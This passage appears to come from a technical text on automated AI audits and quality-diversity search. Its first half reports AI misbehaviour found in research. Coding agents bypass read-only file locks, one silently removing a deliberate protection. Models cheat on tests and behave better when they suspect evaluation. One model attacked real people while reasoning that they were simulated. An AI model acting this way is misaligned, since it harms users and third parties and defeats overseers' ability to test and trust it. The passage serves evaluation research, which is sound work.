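Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, use the judge's instructions to exclude cheating that the user invited. Their scenarios contain an impossible test and an explicit request to leave the tests alone. The judge must not flag an assistant that edits a test after the user has allowed it, softened the request or demanded success by any means. This makes sense for a study of unprompted cheating, but real users do put pressure on assistants, and Petrova and Burden wrote their scenarios to include that pressure. A scenario that invites misbehavior is therefore degenerate only if the designers are looking for uninvited misbehavior.

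Sometimes the model does what the judge reports but has a fair reason. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested whether coding agents respect a locked file. The user asks for a change that requires editing the file, but the edit fails because the file is read-only. The agent got around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 audits, depending on the model.

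These figures may not show misconduct, because an agent could reasonably take the lock for a mistake in the file's settings. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the audits with a written project rule against editing or unlocking read-only files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer bypassed the lock in any audit, while Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100. A search that ranked the two versions by violation rate would put the one without the rule far ahead, even though violations in the version with the rule are much better evidence of misconduct.

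Some violations in the first version were not innocent. In one audit, GPT-5.6 Terra recognised that someone had deliberately protected the file, then removed the protection without telling the user. Lim and Neo have their judge mark verdicts close to the boundary as tough calls, so readers can count the doubtful cases separately.

The judge can also be wrong about what happened. In Souly and colleagues' audits, the models acted as research assistants in an AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. The judge flagged a small share of the transcripts. People read a sample of the flagged transcripts and found no sabotage. In most of them, the model had made a poor choice and given a reasonable justification for it.

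Such a result is likely whenever the behaviour is rare. Suppose a judge flags 90% of transcripts with real sabotage and 1% of innocent ones. If one transcript in 1,000 contains sabotage, only about 8% of the flags are correct. For a behaviour that occurs in 30% of transcripts, the same error rates make about 97% of the flags correct. The composite fitness's bonus for unusual behaviour therefore directs the search towards the behaviours on which the judge's flags are least reliable.

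A judge can also score a scenario accurately but mislabel the kind of bad behaviour in it. Petrova and Burden compared their judge with human raters on 50 scenarios. The scores had a correlation of 0.84, but agreement on which of the listed kinds of bad behaviour had occurred was only 0.11 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). A search that used those labels as its descriptor could put many results in the wrong cells.

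People can misread transcripts too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming transcripts in which a grader had accused Claude Fable 5.2 of cheating. peralice at first suspected bugs in the grader, but on a closer look found that the model had misstated the numbers in its own code, and that the difference mattered.

### Scenarios the model recognises as tests

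An auditor that invents a whole company in a few minutes leaves clues that the company is fake. The files may be too tidy, or the confidential password may turn up just when the model needs it. A model that recognizes the test may behave differently. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

The direction of the resulting error depends on the model. Let q be the share of audits that the model takes for tests, a its rate of misbehaviour in those, and b its rate when it thinks the situation is real. The audit then measures

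q × a + (1 − q) × b

Let q be the fraction of audit scenarios in which the model suspects a test, a its rate of misbehavior in those scenarios, and b its rate in the rest. If the model never mistakes real work for a test, its true rate is b, and the audit's error is q × (a − b). The audit therefore understates the risk if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, and overstates it if the model behaves worse because it thinks nothing is at stake.

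Recent models provide evidence for both. In peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in a honeypot, an environment with a planted opportunity to do so. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced this to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and the chart covers a single change to a prompt, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

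An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows the other direction. During a test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise by tampering with software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. In the recreation, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated.

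Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so its belief that it was in a simulation may have been partly an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

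Selection changes which of these cases end up in an archive. When a is smaller than b, scenarios that the model recognises as tests score low and drop out. The scenarios that remain will tend to be more convincing, but the search will miss dangers that arise only in situations that look like tests. When a is larger than b, recognisable scenarios score higher, and the search will produce more of them.

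Evaluation awareness is now common enough for this to matter. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators examined the model's internal activity during automated audits, and a judge scored what they found. In 43% of transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this appeared to shape a choice it made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

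The two figures measure different things, since a model can consider a possibility and then act as if the situation were real. Still, if q were near 0.96, an audit would measure a almost exclusively and reveal very little about b. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often awareness occurs (q) but gives little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour (a − b).

### Making scenarios harder to recognise

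Souly and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model may suspect it is being tested. Environment-driven awareness comes from flaws in the simulation, such as a tool that gives inconsistent results, while task-driven awareness comes from the situation itself. A model suddenly ordered to retrain its own successor has some reason to suspect a test, however well the auditor imitates the office software. The same task would probably raise the same suspicion in real use, so removing that suspicion from the audit could make the audit less accurate.

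Anthropic's Petri 2.0 mainly tries to remove the first kind. A realism classifier, which is a language model instructed to spot implausible behaviour, checks each of the auditor's messages before the audited model receives it and can send it back for rewriting. Anthropic also rewrote the seeds by hand, adding background detail and making the temptation appear later and less conspicuously.

Anthropic measured how much each change helped by auditing ten models with two different auditors and three judges. Among Claude models, the new seeds alone reduced the rate at which models said they suspected a test by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. If the changes worked independently, about 49% of the original rate would remain (0.783 × 0.628). The observed 53% is close to that, so the two changes seem to remove largely different clues.

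Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, but several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that this was likely because some models had overlooked the temptation, which now sat among ordinary material, so a low score in such an audit doesn't show restraint. These results also cover only suspicions that models put into words.

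Kissane and colleagues therefore used a measure that doesn't depend on the audited model's statements. They showed a judge an audit transcript next to a real one and asked which was more likely to come from a real user. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit, so audits that were indistinguishable from real transcripts would score 50%.

The auditor then received real system prompts, tool definitions and program code to copy from. In 50 audits per condition, all with impossible tests, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge flagged audits as "too clean" much less often. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate did not change significantly.

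That last result has several possible explanations. Sonnet 4.5 may cheat equally often whether or not it suspects a test, so that a − b is near zero. Or it may change its behaviour only when it is almost certain it is being tested, a possibility Kissane and colleagues raise, and these audits may not have made it that certain. Also, with only 50 audits per condition, a difference of 10 percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

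Better props barely improved a scenario in which the model learns that its operators are about to shut it down and replace it. The table shows these results alongside those of Lim and Neo, whose auditor instead receives the beginning of a real coding session and continues it for up to three exchanges.

| Source | Transcripts | Realism win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | Impossible test, standard Petri | 4.6% |
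| Kissane and colleagues | Impossible test, real resources | 32.8% |
| Kissane and colleagues | Shutdown, real resources | near 0% |
| Kissane and colleagues | Shutdown, rewritten seed | 15.0% |
| Kissane and colleagues | Shutdown, rewritten seed and real resources | 19.3% |
| Lim and Neo | Scenario built from scratch | 29% |
| Lim and Neo | Continuation of a real session | 42% |
| Lim and Neo | The real sessions themselves | 43% |

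The two studies used different judges and different real transcripts, so only comparisons within a study are meaningful. Lim and Neo's last row is a useful control because it shows how the judge rates sessions known to be real. However, much of the match between 42% and 43% is due to the method, since each continuation still contains the real opening. Lim and Neo's audits also share a weakness with Petri 2.0. In several audits meant to tempt the agent with a colleague's login details, the agent never ran a command that would have revealed them.

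The strongest result on realism comes from Souly and colleagues, who reconstructed the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had the auditor simulate tasks from their institute's own use of it. When shown a simulated and a real session in random order, most models identified the simulation less often than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. The same models still picked out the sabotage scenarios, and their reasoning often mentioned the high stakes, which the ordinary tasks lacked.

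### The win rate is a proxy too

Achu Menon, in a research programme for newcomers to AI safety, tested how much the win rate depends on the order in which the judge sees the transcripts. Menon paired ten audit transcripts with ten real conversations and showed each pair in both orders. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, an audit's win rate was 30 to 43 percentage points higher when it came second. With Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. Sonnet 4.5 judged that one transcript read like a carefully constructed evaluation when it came first, but classified it as genuine work when it came second.

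Showing every pair in both orders makes the test fairer, but it doesn't remove the effect of the bias. Suppose the judge simply picks the second transcript as real in a share k of cases, and otherwise judges by content and picks the audit with probability v. The audit's win rate is (1 − k)v when it comes first and k + (1 − k)v when it comes second. The difference between the two is k, and their average is

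k/2 + (1 − k)v

Even if the judge recognised every audit by its content (v = 0), the audits would still have a win rate of k/2. For Sonnet 4.5, that is 15% to 22%, compared with the 28% to 45% that Menon measured after balancing the order. For Opus 4.5, it is about 4%, compared with 4.4% to 7%. On this simple model, position accounts for a good part of Sonnet's win rates and most of Opus's. A judge that chose by position alone would give the audits a win rate of 50%, the same as a perfect imitation would get.

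Menon also had the judges rate each transcript alone, from 0 to 10. No audit scored higher than any real conversation, which would predict a win rate of zero. But ratings of single transcripts can also be wrong. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests. Menon leaves open whether paired comparisons or single ratings better reflect the awareness that matters during an audit, when the model has no second transcript to compare and nobody has asked it whether the conversation is real.

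The criticism is a stronger reason to doubt a win rate than to doubt a difference between two methods. Kissane and colleagues used Sonnet 4.5, the more biased of Menon's two judges, so their 32.8% win rate may well be too high. The improvement they report is more secure, because ratings of single transcripts and the audited model's own remarks about being tested both moved in the same direction. Lim and Neo use the same judge for audits and real sessions, so its bias should affect both in much the same way.

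Random order could also have pulled Souly and colleagues' result towards chance, but two of their other findings make it unlikely that position explains all of it. Their models could still pick out sabotage scenarios in the same kind of comparison. When asked about one session at a time, the models also labelled simulated ordinary tasks as tests about as often as they did real ones.

A search that selected scenarios by their win rate would also favour those the judge gets wrong, as happens with any filter that becomes part of the fitness. Even a true win rate of 50% would not establish how suspicion affects behaviour. Estimating a − b requires changing what the model believes while keeping the temptation the same. peralice's added line comes close, but it only shows the effect of telling the model that it is in a test.

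## When diversity itself is scored: novelty, interestingness and repeated flaws

When a search keeps returning variations on one trick, the usual fix is to reward difference. MAP-Elites does this by keeping the best result in every cell, and other searches add a bonus for novelty. But a search can only reward differences it can measure, and that measure is another proxy.

Sealed mazes could fill all 100 cells of the example archive because a seal leaves the wall count and the distance free to vary. An exploit can win every cell if it keeps working as the descriptor changes. Adding features doesn't help if the exploit leaves those free to vary too. A third feature with ten bands, such as the number of dead ends, might only give the search 1,000 cells to fill with sealed mazes. The length of the shortest route from start to goal would be a better feature, because a sealed maze has no such route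 and so can't be placed in any cell.

### Fooling images

The clearest real case comes from image classifiers, which are neural networks that take a picture and give a confidence for each class they have learned. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used MAP-Elites to search for images that such a network would classify with high confidence. They did this for two networks, one that recognised the handwritten digits 0 to 9 and one that sorted photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, such as starfish and baseball.

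The archive had one cell per class, and the fitness in each cell was the network's confidence that the image belonged to that class. A mutated image replaced the current elite in every cell where it scored higher, so one image could occupy several cells at once.

Nguyen and colleagues encoded the images in two ways. The direct encoding stored a number for each pixel (three for colour images). The indirect encoding used a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position and so tends to produce symmetry and repetition. On the website Picbreeder, people had already used CPPNs to breed recognisable pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The photograph classifier often gave those pictures labels related to the breeders' own. This encoding could therefore produce recognisable images, which Nguyen and colleagues had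 hoped to get.

Instead, most of the images were unrecognisable to people. The digit images looked nothing like handwriting, yet the network was almost certain about them.

| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| Photographs | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Photographs | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

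For comparison, the photograph network's median confidence on real photographs that it classified correctly was 86.7%. A threshold on confidence could not have separated the evolved images from real photographs. Even the direct encoding, which did much worse against this network, produced images for 45 classes with at least 99% confidence.

The archive was also visually diverse and would have scored highly on a measure of visual variety. The image for baseball had red stitching on a white background, the one for starfish combined the orange of the animal with the blue of water, and the one for remote control was a grid of buttons. Many images repeated one element, and when Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly. The images looked different because each class has its own distinctive features, but they exploited the same flaw. A few of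 those features were enough for the network to assign the class, even without the whole object.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that classifiers can be fooled because they learn to divide the space of all possible images among their classes, so the region assigned to starfish is far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. A search can go deep into that region, where confidence is high but there are no photographs. This is the extremal Goodhart effect described earlier. A model that also estimated how probable an image is might discount such images, but at the time no such model could handle photographs this large.

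Using several networks helped only partly. When the score was the average confidence of three networks with different designs, the search still found images that scored at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes, and the median score was 65.2%. The networks had all trained on the same photographs, so they probably shared some errors.

### Retraining the classifier

An obvious response is to train the classifier on the images that fooled it. Nguyen and colleagues added those images to the training set as a new class, trained a new network, and ran the search again.

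This failed with digits. They repeated the process up to a fifteenth network, by which time a quarter of the training images were fooling images, but the search still found images that this network classified as digits with a median confidence of 99.15%. The median fell below 97% for only two of the networks in between, to 73% and 76%, and recovered each time.

With photographs, a single round reduced the median from 88.1% to 11.7%, but this was because the network had learned to detect the generator's style rather than what a starfish is. When Nguyen and colleagues gave it 70 recognisable CPPN images from Picbreeder that were new to it, it put 45 of them into the fooling class. A filter like this would keep fooling images out of an archive, but it would also reject most of the good images that the same generator can make.

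### The same search as a creative tool

The same group used almost the same method for a more optimistic project called Innovation Engines. Lehman, Risi and Clune describe the first version in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*. It also used the 1,000 ImageNet classes as cells, the network's confidence as fitness and CPPNs as the encoding, yet many of its images resembled creative depictions of real objects. The researchers report that images from both projects won an award at a university art show, apparently the same one.

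The two descriptions differ mainly in the standard used to judge the images. Nguyen and colleagues asked whether people would recognise an image without being told its class, and found that they usually would not. They also note that, for many images, people who know the label can begin to see why the network assigned it. The images therefore fail as pictures that people can identify unaided, but many succeed as witty pictures with titles.

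Lehman, Risi and Clune tested the second target on 3D objects. Their program drew each object from six angles and multiplied the network's six confidence scores, so a trick that worked from only one side scored badly. They then asked 23 people to rank three pictures by resemblance to a named category. The pictures showed an object that the network had placed in that category with over 95% confidence, an object that it had given about 20% confidence, and an object from a different category. Across the 20 questions, the object from the wrong category was never the group's favourite. People's rankings often agreed with the network's, but the participants knew the category in advance, and the questions covered only categories where the search had succeeded.

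Average confidence rose significantly when the search could also change the background colour, which shows that part of the score came from something other than the object. A network trained on photographs may recognise a fish partly by the water around it, so a blue background can raise the score without improving the fish.

### Why raw novelty rewards noise

In these searches, the classifier defined the cells. Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, needs no cells or classes. It rewards a result for being far from the results most like it:

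novelty(x) = (1/k) × Σ distance(x, xᵢ), summed over the k nearest neighbours xᵢ

The outcome depends entirely on the distance. For the mazes, the simplest distance is the number of squares on which two grids differ. If each of the 256 squares is a wall with probability q, two random mazes differ on average on

256 × 2q(1 − q)

squares. That is about 76 squares when 18% of the grid is wall, and 128 when half of it is. No generator that draws mazes independently from one distribution can exceed 128 on average, so a grid of coin flips already achieves the maximum. The search therefore has no reason to prefer a designed maze to static. Static is also bad for training. Long routes through random walls become rare once fewer than about 59% of the squares are open, so many of these mazes have no path to the goal.

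Entropy has the same problem. A square's entropy, −Σ p log₂ p over its two possible states, measures how unpredictable it is. A grid of independent squares has an entropy of 174 bits at 18% walls and 256 bits at 50%, which is the maximum for any generator. Both measures increase with unpredictability, so they give noise the highest scores. A person sees little difference between two screens of static, but a program comparing them square by square counts them as very different.

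Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue in *OMNI* that the many formulas researchers have tried for novelty, diversity and curiosity are subject to Goodhart's law, because optimising them often produces results that fit the formula but miss its purpose. An agent rewarded for novelty, for instance, may produce many trivial solutions that differ only superficially.

### Counting ideas with the Vendi Score

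The Vendi Score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng introduced in 2022, shows how much depends on the choice of similarity. It estimates how many effectively different items a collection contains. The user supplies a function that gives the similarity of any two items, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For n items, these values form an n by n matrix K. Dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ add up to 1, and the score is

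Vendi Score = exp( −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ )

where terms with λᵢ = 0 count as zero. If all the items are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is 1. If no two items have anything in common, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n.

Suppose an archive holds 100 mazes built on two ideas. In 50, walls seal off the goal, and in the other 50, an arrangement of walls crashes the maze program. All the other walls are random. If the similarity is 1 for mazes that share an idea and 0 otherwise, K consists of two blocks of ones. Two eigenvalues are then ½ and the rest are 0, so the score is exp(ln 2) = 2. If 90 mazes had sealed goals and only 10 crashed the program, the score would be about 1.4.

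Now suppose the similarity depends only on the pixels, starting at 1 for identical grids and halving with every ten squares that differ. With 18% walls, two of these mazes differ on about 76 squares, so their similarity is about 0.005. The similarity matrix is almost the same as one for 100 unrelated items, and the score is just under 100.

The score can also change between measures that compare only pixels. If similarity is the share of squares that match, two random mazes have a similarity of about 0.70, because most squares are open in both, and the score is about 7. The same archive can therefore score 2, 7 or 100, although none of its mazes can be used for training. The score ignores quality, and it reflects the two ideas only if the similarity function already distinguishes them. Grouping mazes by how agents behave in them is one way to get closer to such a function.

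### Borrowing a sense of similarity

Many researchers now use a foundation model, a large neural network trained on very broad data, to measure similarity. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to artificial life, the study of simulations in which simple rules produce lifelike behaviour. Its method, ASAL, mostly uses CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the internet. CLIP turns an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The inner product of two embeddings, written ⟨ , ⟩, measures how similar they are.

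Let θ stand for the settings of a simulation, z_T(θ) for the embedding of its image after T steps, and w_T for the embedding of a text prompt for that moment. ASAL has three objectives:

- Supervised target: find the θ that maximises the average over T of ⟨z_T(θ), w_T⟩. The simulation should look like what the prompt describes, for example "a caterpillar".
- Open-endedness: find the θ that minimises the average over T of max over T′ < T of ⟨z_T(θ), z_T′(θ)⟩. The simulation should keep producing images unlike any of its own earlier ones.
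- Illumination: find a set of settings that minimises the average over θ and T of max over θ′ ≠ θ of ⟨z_T(θ), z_T(θ′)⟩. Each simulation in the set should look unlike the one nearest to it.

Kumar and colleagues tested the second objective on the family of rules that includes Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The family has only 262,144 rules, so they ran all of them. The Game of Life, famous for its endless variety, scored in the top 5%. This gives the score some support, but up to about 13,000 rules could have scored higher. Kumar and colleagues describe the highest-scoring rules as neither settling down nor exploding.

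They used the third objective on Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life. The search kept 8,192 simulations, repeatedly added mutated copies and removed the ones closest to their neighbours. It found many forms nobody had seen before, which resembled cells and bacteria under a microscope. In Boids, a simulation of bird-like objects, it rediscovered flocking and also found groups that snake or circle.

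CLIP seems to reduce the problem with static. When Kumar and colleagues replaced it with a comparison of raw pixels, the sets looked less diverse to a human eye. DINOv2, a model trained on images alone, did almost as well as CLIP. In the Game of Life family, the rule with the highest pixel novelty soon stopped changing much in CLIP's embedding. That last comparison favours CLIP because it uses CLIP's own measure.

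Kumar and colleagues call the embedding a proxy for a human's representation, and say that under their definition of open-endedness, the subjective part of the judgement is the choice of embedding. They acknowledge that not everything novel is interesting, and that their models process only single images, and they suggest video models as a next step. Yet they say that novelty in the embedding yields novelty for a human observer, because the two representations are related. The fooling images are a reason to doubt this, because they show that a representation can match human judgement on ordinary images but not on the unusual ones that a search finds.

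The simulation's rules limit how far the search can go. Kumar and colleagues left neural cellular automata, whose rules are set by a neural network, out of the open-endedness search because they suspected that such flexible rules might produce no meaningful structure. But restricting the generator does not always make exploitation harder. In the fooling-image experiments, images produced with the structured CPPN encoding fooled the network trained on photographs far more successfully than images whose pixels could vary freely.

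### Letting a second model set the targets

In ASAL's first objective, a person writes the prompts. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) describes ASAL++, in which a second model, Gemma-3, does this job. The search first fits a Lenia simulation to a prompt such as "a microbe". Gemma-3 then receives a video of the result and proposes the next prompt, with instructions to be bold and to pick a direction that differs from the past. The search restarts from the best settings so far, and the cycle runs eight times.

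The method can fit each simulation to the newest prompt alone or to the whole sequence of prompts. Baid and colleagues measured novelty within each simulation as 1 minus the highest similarity to an earlier frame. Over nine starting prompts, fitting to the newest prompt raised this score by an average of 0.009 from the first simulation to the last, with an error of 0.004. Fitting to the whole sequence raised it by 0.002 with the same error, which is not a detectable gain. The average scores were only about 0.05, so even the more novel simulations mostly produced frames that were very similar to earlier ones as measured by CLIP.

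The second variant produced sequences that were easier to follow, such as from a microbe to clusters to moving clusters. But it also got stuck. Starting from "a flower", Gemma-3 repeated the word "fragment" in each of the last four rounds, and in some runs the pattern vanished from the screen and never came back. Asking a model for something different does not guarantee a new idea, or one that the simulation can show.

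### An archive as diverse as people's, but partly noise

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's choices with those of people. Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its human users with a vision-language model, a language model that can also process images. Each run consisted of 2,000 sessions. In each session, Gemini 2.5 Pro started from a published image or a random batch, chose parents for 20 generations and published one result. In some runs, Earle and colleagues gave each session one of up to 1,000 personalities, such as a user looking for the red of dry terracotta.

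They scored the archives in three ways. Semantic recall measures how close the archive comes to depicting each of 1,824 common nouns. For visual coverage, they selected 100 images that are far apart in an embedding and measured how large the spheres around them must be to contain the whole archive. Semantic coverage is the same measure applied to model-written captions of the images. Higher is better for all three.

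| Who chose the images | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| One model without personalities | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| The same model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

With 1,000 personalities, the model's archive matched the human one on semantic coverage and nearly matched it on recall. But 10% to 20% of its images were busy, uninterpretable patterns, which almost never appeared in the other runs. Earle and colleagues compare these patterns to adversarial attacks, inputs that mislead a network, and on their project page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, to the fooling images.

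This could happen because of how the measures work. The captioning model has to write a sentence about every image, and a pattern that resembles nothing in particular may get almost any description, so different patterns of this kind can end up far apart in the space of captions. Coverage depends mainly on the images that lie farthest apart. In an archive of 2,000, a share of 10% to 20% is 200 to 400 images, enough to supply all 100 representatives. The problem would not show up in recall, which uses only the best image for each noun.

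Coverage also hardly differed between the default model and random choice, even though the default runs contained dozens of near-copies of the same fox-like and fishbone-like forms. Ratings from a model were no better at preventing copies. In one run shown on the project page, in which the agents could remember their last ten steps, the top-rated images all showed soda-can lids from above, and each had the maximum rating of 5.

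### Asking a model what is interesting

A more direct approach is to describe the tasks to a language model and ask which ones are worth learning. Zhang and colleagues took this approach in OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness). They started from learning progress, the recent change in an agent's success rate on a task. This measure gives low scores to some of the degenerate levels described earlier, because the success rate stays at zero on an impossible task and near one half on a coin flip, apart from random variation in the estimate. But an agent can make progress forever on tasks that add nothing, such as arranging silverware in slightly new ways.

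Zhang and colleagues therefore combined two judgements:

1. The program estimates the agent's learning progress on each task and gives tasks with more progress a higher chance of selection.
2. A language model receives a description of the environment, a list of tasks the agent already does well, and the tasks to be judged. It predicts which of these a person would find interesting.
3. The program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001, rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, and draws the next training tasks.

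The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. Zhang and colleagues treated 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood. They also added 1,023 tasks on which the agent always failed. The second test used BabyAI, which has 1,364 tasks in a small grid world with instructions in simple English. The third used a simulated kitchen with no limit on the number of tasks. In the kitchen, the language model GPT-4 proposed new tasks and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had done them, while the other two methods drew tasks at random.

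| Tasks chosen by | Crafter, interesting | Crafter, interesting or boring | BabyAI | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 4 | 2 |
| Learning progress and a language model | 14 | 82 | 8 | 13 |

The figures are median numbers of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned at a success rate of 20% in Crafter and BabyAI, and 60% in the kitchen. In Crafter, the agent trained with the language model's help even learned more of the boring tasks, although it rarely trained on them. An agent that can collect one piece of wood and has moved on to harder tasks can apparently collect five without much extra practice.

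These results show that a language model is good at recognising repetition. Zhang and colleagues also tried boring tasks that combined two interesting ones or renamed them ("gather wood" for "collect wood"), and the model still helped. In Crafter and BabyAI, it did almost as well as an oracle judge that Zhang and colleagues built around their own idea of what is interesting, so the comparison is little evidence of how well the model judges tasks whose value is disputed. The kitchen result is harder to interpret because most randomly generated tasks were too difficult. GPT-4's advantage may have come as much from proposing feasible tasks as from proposing interesting ones.

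*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the idea to whole environments written as code. A language model writes each new task after reading a small batch of related ones from the archive, since it cannot consider the whole archive. The system then looks up the most similar stored tasks and has a model judge whether the new one is interesting in comparison. The paper's rationale is that judging a solution is often easier than producing a good one, and it likens this check to a researcher searching the literature before publishing.

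The step guards against duplicates, but it becomes less reliable as new ideas become rarer, as with a judge looking for rare misbehaviour. If it accepts 90% of new ideas and 5% of disguised repeats, repeats make up a third of the accepted tasks when one proposal in ten is new, and 85% when one in 100 is new. Comparing descriptions may also miss a flaw that two tasks share. Crossing a bridge and climbing a tower are different ideas, but both tasks are worthless if their checkers report success before the agent has moved.

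Zhang and colleagues accept that their judge is another proxy. They write that, by Goodhart's law, any such model will reveal pathologies once something optimises against it, for example when a task generator is trained to produce whatever the judge rates as interesting. In their own Crafter and BabyAI experiments, the judge only sorted a fixed list of tasks, so no generator could learn to exploit it. The good results there don't show how the judge would perform if a generator were trained against it.

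The proposed remedy is to keep correcting the judge with feedback from people. This resembles retraining the image classifiers, except that people supply the corrections instead of a rule that labels every evolved image as fake. People can mark some of the generator's unusual results as good, which might keep the judge from rejecting the generator's whole style. But the digit networks could still be fooled after fourteen rounds of correction, each with at least 1,000 new examples, and human judgements are much more expensive to collect than automatic labels.

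## When luck fills the archive: noisy scores and re-evaluation

An archive can fill with bad entries even when the fitness and descriptor are sensible measures, because many scores depend partly on chance. A simulated robot that starts each run in a slightly different pose may walk in one run and fall in the next. Because MAP-Elites normally scores each candidate only once, it tends to keep lucky ones.

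Suppose 50 candidates fall into one cell. All of them have a true fitness of 0, and the program scores each one once, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The highest of 50 such scores averages about 2.25, and the archive records it as the elite's fitness. If the program tests the elite again, the new score averages 0, because the luck does not carry over. (True fitness here means the average over endless evaluations, which can still be a poor measure of the target.)

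With 100 cells like this, the archive has a QD-score of about 225, even though no elite is better than the candidates it beat. With 1,000 candidates per cell, the elites' recorded scores would average 3.24, but their true scores would still be 0. In the maze search, if 50 mazes in a cell all have a true failure rate of 0.5, the highest failure rate recorded over 20 attempts per maze averages about 0.75.

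A lucky score also keeps better candidates out of the archive. A newcomer with a true fitness of 1 beats an elite recorded at 2.25 only about 11% of the time. The elite's offspring make this worse, because each near-copy is scored with new noise, and eventually one gets an even higher score.

Noise in the descriptor creates false diversity in much the same way. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that walks on four legs, but whose gait the search stores as three-legged because of a faulty sensor reading. Real three-legged gaits are slower, so they can't replace it, and the archive ends up with no real three-legged gait.

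One solution can fill many cells this way. Suppose the grid has two features, and the noise in each has a standard deviation of one cell width. A solution whose true position is the centre of a cell then lands in that cell only about 15% of the time. A thousand near-copies of it would probably fill the 5 by 5 block around it, so one behaviour would look like 25 different ones. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) cites earlier work showing that MAP-Elites favours solutions with erratic descriptors, because they reach more cells and so survive more easily.

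### Illusory and corrected archives

*Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "illusory archive" for the archive that a search returns, in which scores and positions may be due to luck. Researchers compare it with a corrected archive, which they build as follows.

1. Evaluate every elite M more times, with new random numbers each time.
2. Take the median of its M fitness scores and the median of each descriptor feature. Some researchers use the mean.
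3. Create an empty archive with the same grid, and put each elite in the cell that matches its new descriptor.
4. If two elites land in the same cell, keep the one with the higher new fitness.
5. Add up the new fitnesses to get the corrected QD-score, and compare it with the original:

QD-score loss = (QD-score − corrected QD-score) / QD-score

Flageat and Cully set M to 512 after finding that more evaluations hardly reduced the error, with the result of 16,384 evaluations taken as the truth. For an archive of 1,024 elites, this takes about 524,000 evaluations, and the search does not use their results. That is half the budget of a search that tries a million candidates.

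The 100 cells in the example have a QD-score loss of 100%, but this percentage depends on where the fitness scale starts. Adding 10 to every score, as programs often do to avoid negative numbers, would reduce the loss to 18% (2.25 / 12.25). Losses are therefore comparable only between searches that use the same scale.

Averaging can also hide what a solution does. A robot that walks far to the left in half its runs and far to the right in the other half has an average final position in the middle, where it never ends up. Flageat and Cully acknowledge that taking the mean or median of each feature separately has this problem.

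In *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, Flageat and Cully (2020) added noise to the fitness and descriptor in three tasks, and fewer than 20% of the elites from plain MAP-Elites were in the right cells. In their 2023 benchmark, a version that only tried random controllers, without building on recorded elites, had a higher corrected QD-score than MAP-Elites on a simulated two-legged walker.

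### The hopper that fell over

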